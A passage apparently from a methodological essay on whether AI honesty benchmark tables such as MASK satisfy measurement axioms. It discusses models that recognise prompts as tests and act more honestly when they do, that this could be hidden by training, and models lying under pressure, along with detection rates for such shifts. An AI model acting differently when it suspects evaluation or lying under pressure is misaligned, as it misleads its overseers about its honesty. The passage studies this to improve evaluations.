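If recognition raises every cell in a row by the same amount in log-odds, an additive table stays additive and passes the axiom test, but if it raises only some cells, it can create reversals. The study's check for unlikely answer patterns, with a 10% false-alarm rate, detected at least 90% of the selective cases but only 35% of the uniform ones. Comparing a model's ability estimate with an earlier one detected 84% of the uniform cases. These changes might be harder to detect in a model trained to hide them than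 in one following a prompt.

Recognition can also hide a violation. Suppose Model A in the first example recognises half of the strong-pressure prompts as tests and is honest in 95% of those cases. Its success rate in that column rises from 60% to 77.5%, above Model B's 75%. A now leads in both columns and independence appears to hold, even though B is more honest under real pressure. This may be especially likely under strong pressure, because an extreme scenario can look staged. MASK avoids placeholder names and obviously fictional settings for similar reasons.

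One check is to run the same prompts with and without signs of a test, such as a placeholder company name, and compare the two tables. Another is to look for mentions of testing in the model's reasoning, but a model may detect a test without mentioning it. Dropping the runs that mention a test would also bias the sample in some cells.

### What a failure or a pass implies

If an honesty table fails independence because models rank differently on different kinds of items, a model's honesty on one kind can offset its dishonesty on another in the average. Two models with the same average may then suit different uses. If only cancellation fails, the table no longer supports claims such as "this model's honesty improved twice as much as that one's".

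A failure would not show that honesty is unreal. A person can keep promises to friends but lie to tax inspectors, and both facts are evidence about that person's honesty. Some items would also still be useful. A prompt that reliably gets a model to contradict its belief about a product's safety reveals a problem, whether or not the prompt fits on a scale with others.

A pass would not show that the items measure honesty. A table of TruthfulQA results could satisfy every cancellation axiom and still reflect mainly knowledge, and MASK scores that count evasion as honesty could form an additive scale of caution. Showing that the items measure honesty requires other evidence. For example, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, once it was no longer under pressure. Its answers matched the MASK classification in 83.6% of the cases classed as honest or as lies. This supports the benchmark's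 definition of a lie, but it does not show whether equal differences in the score are equal differences in honesty.
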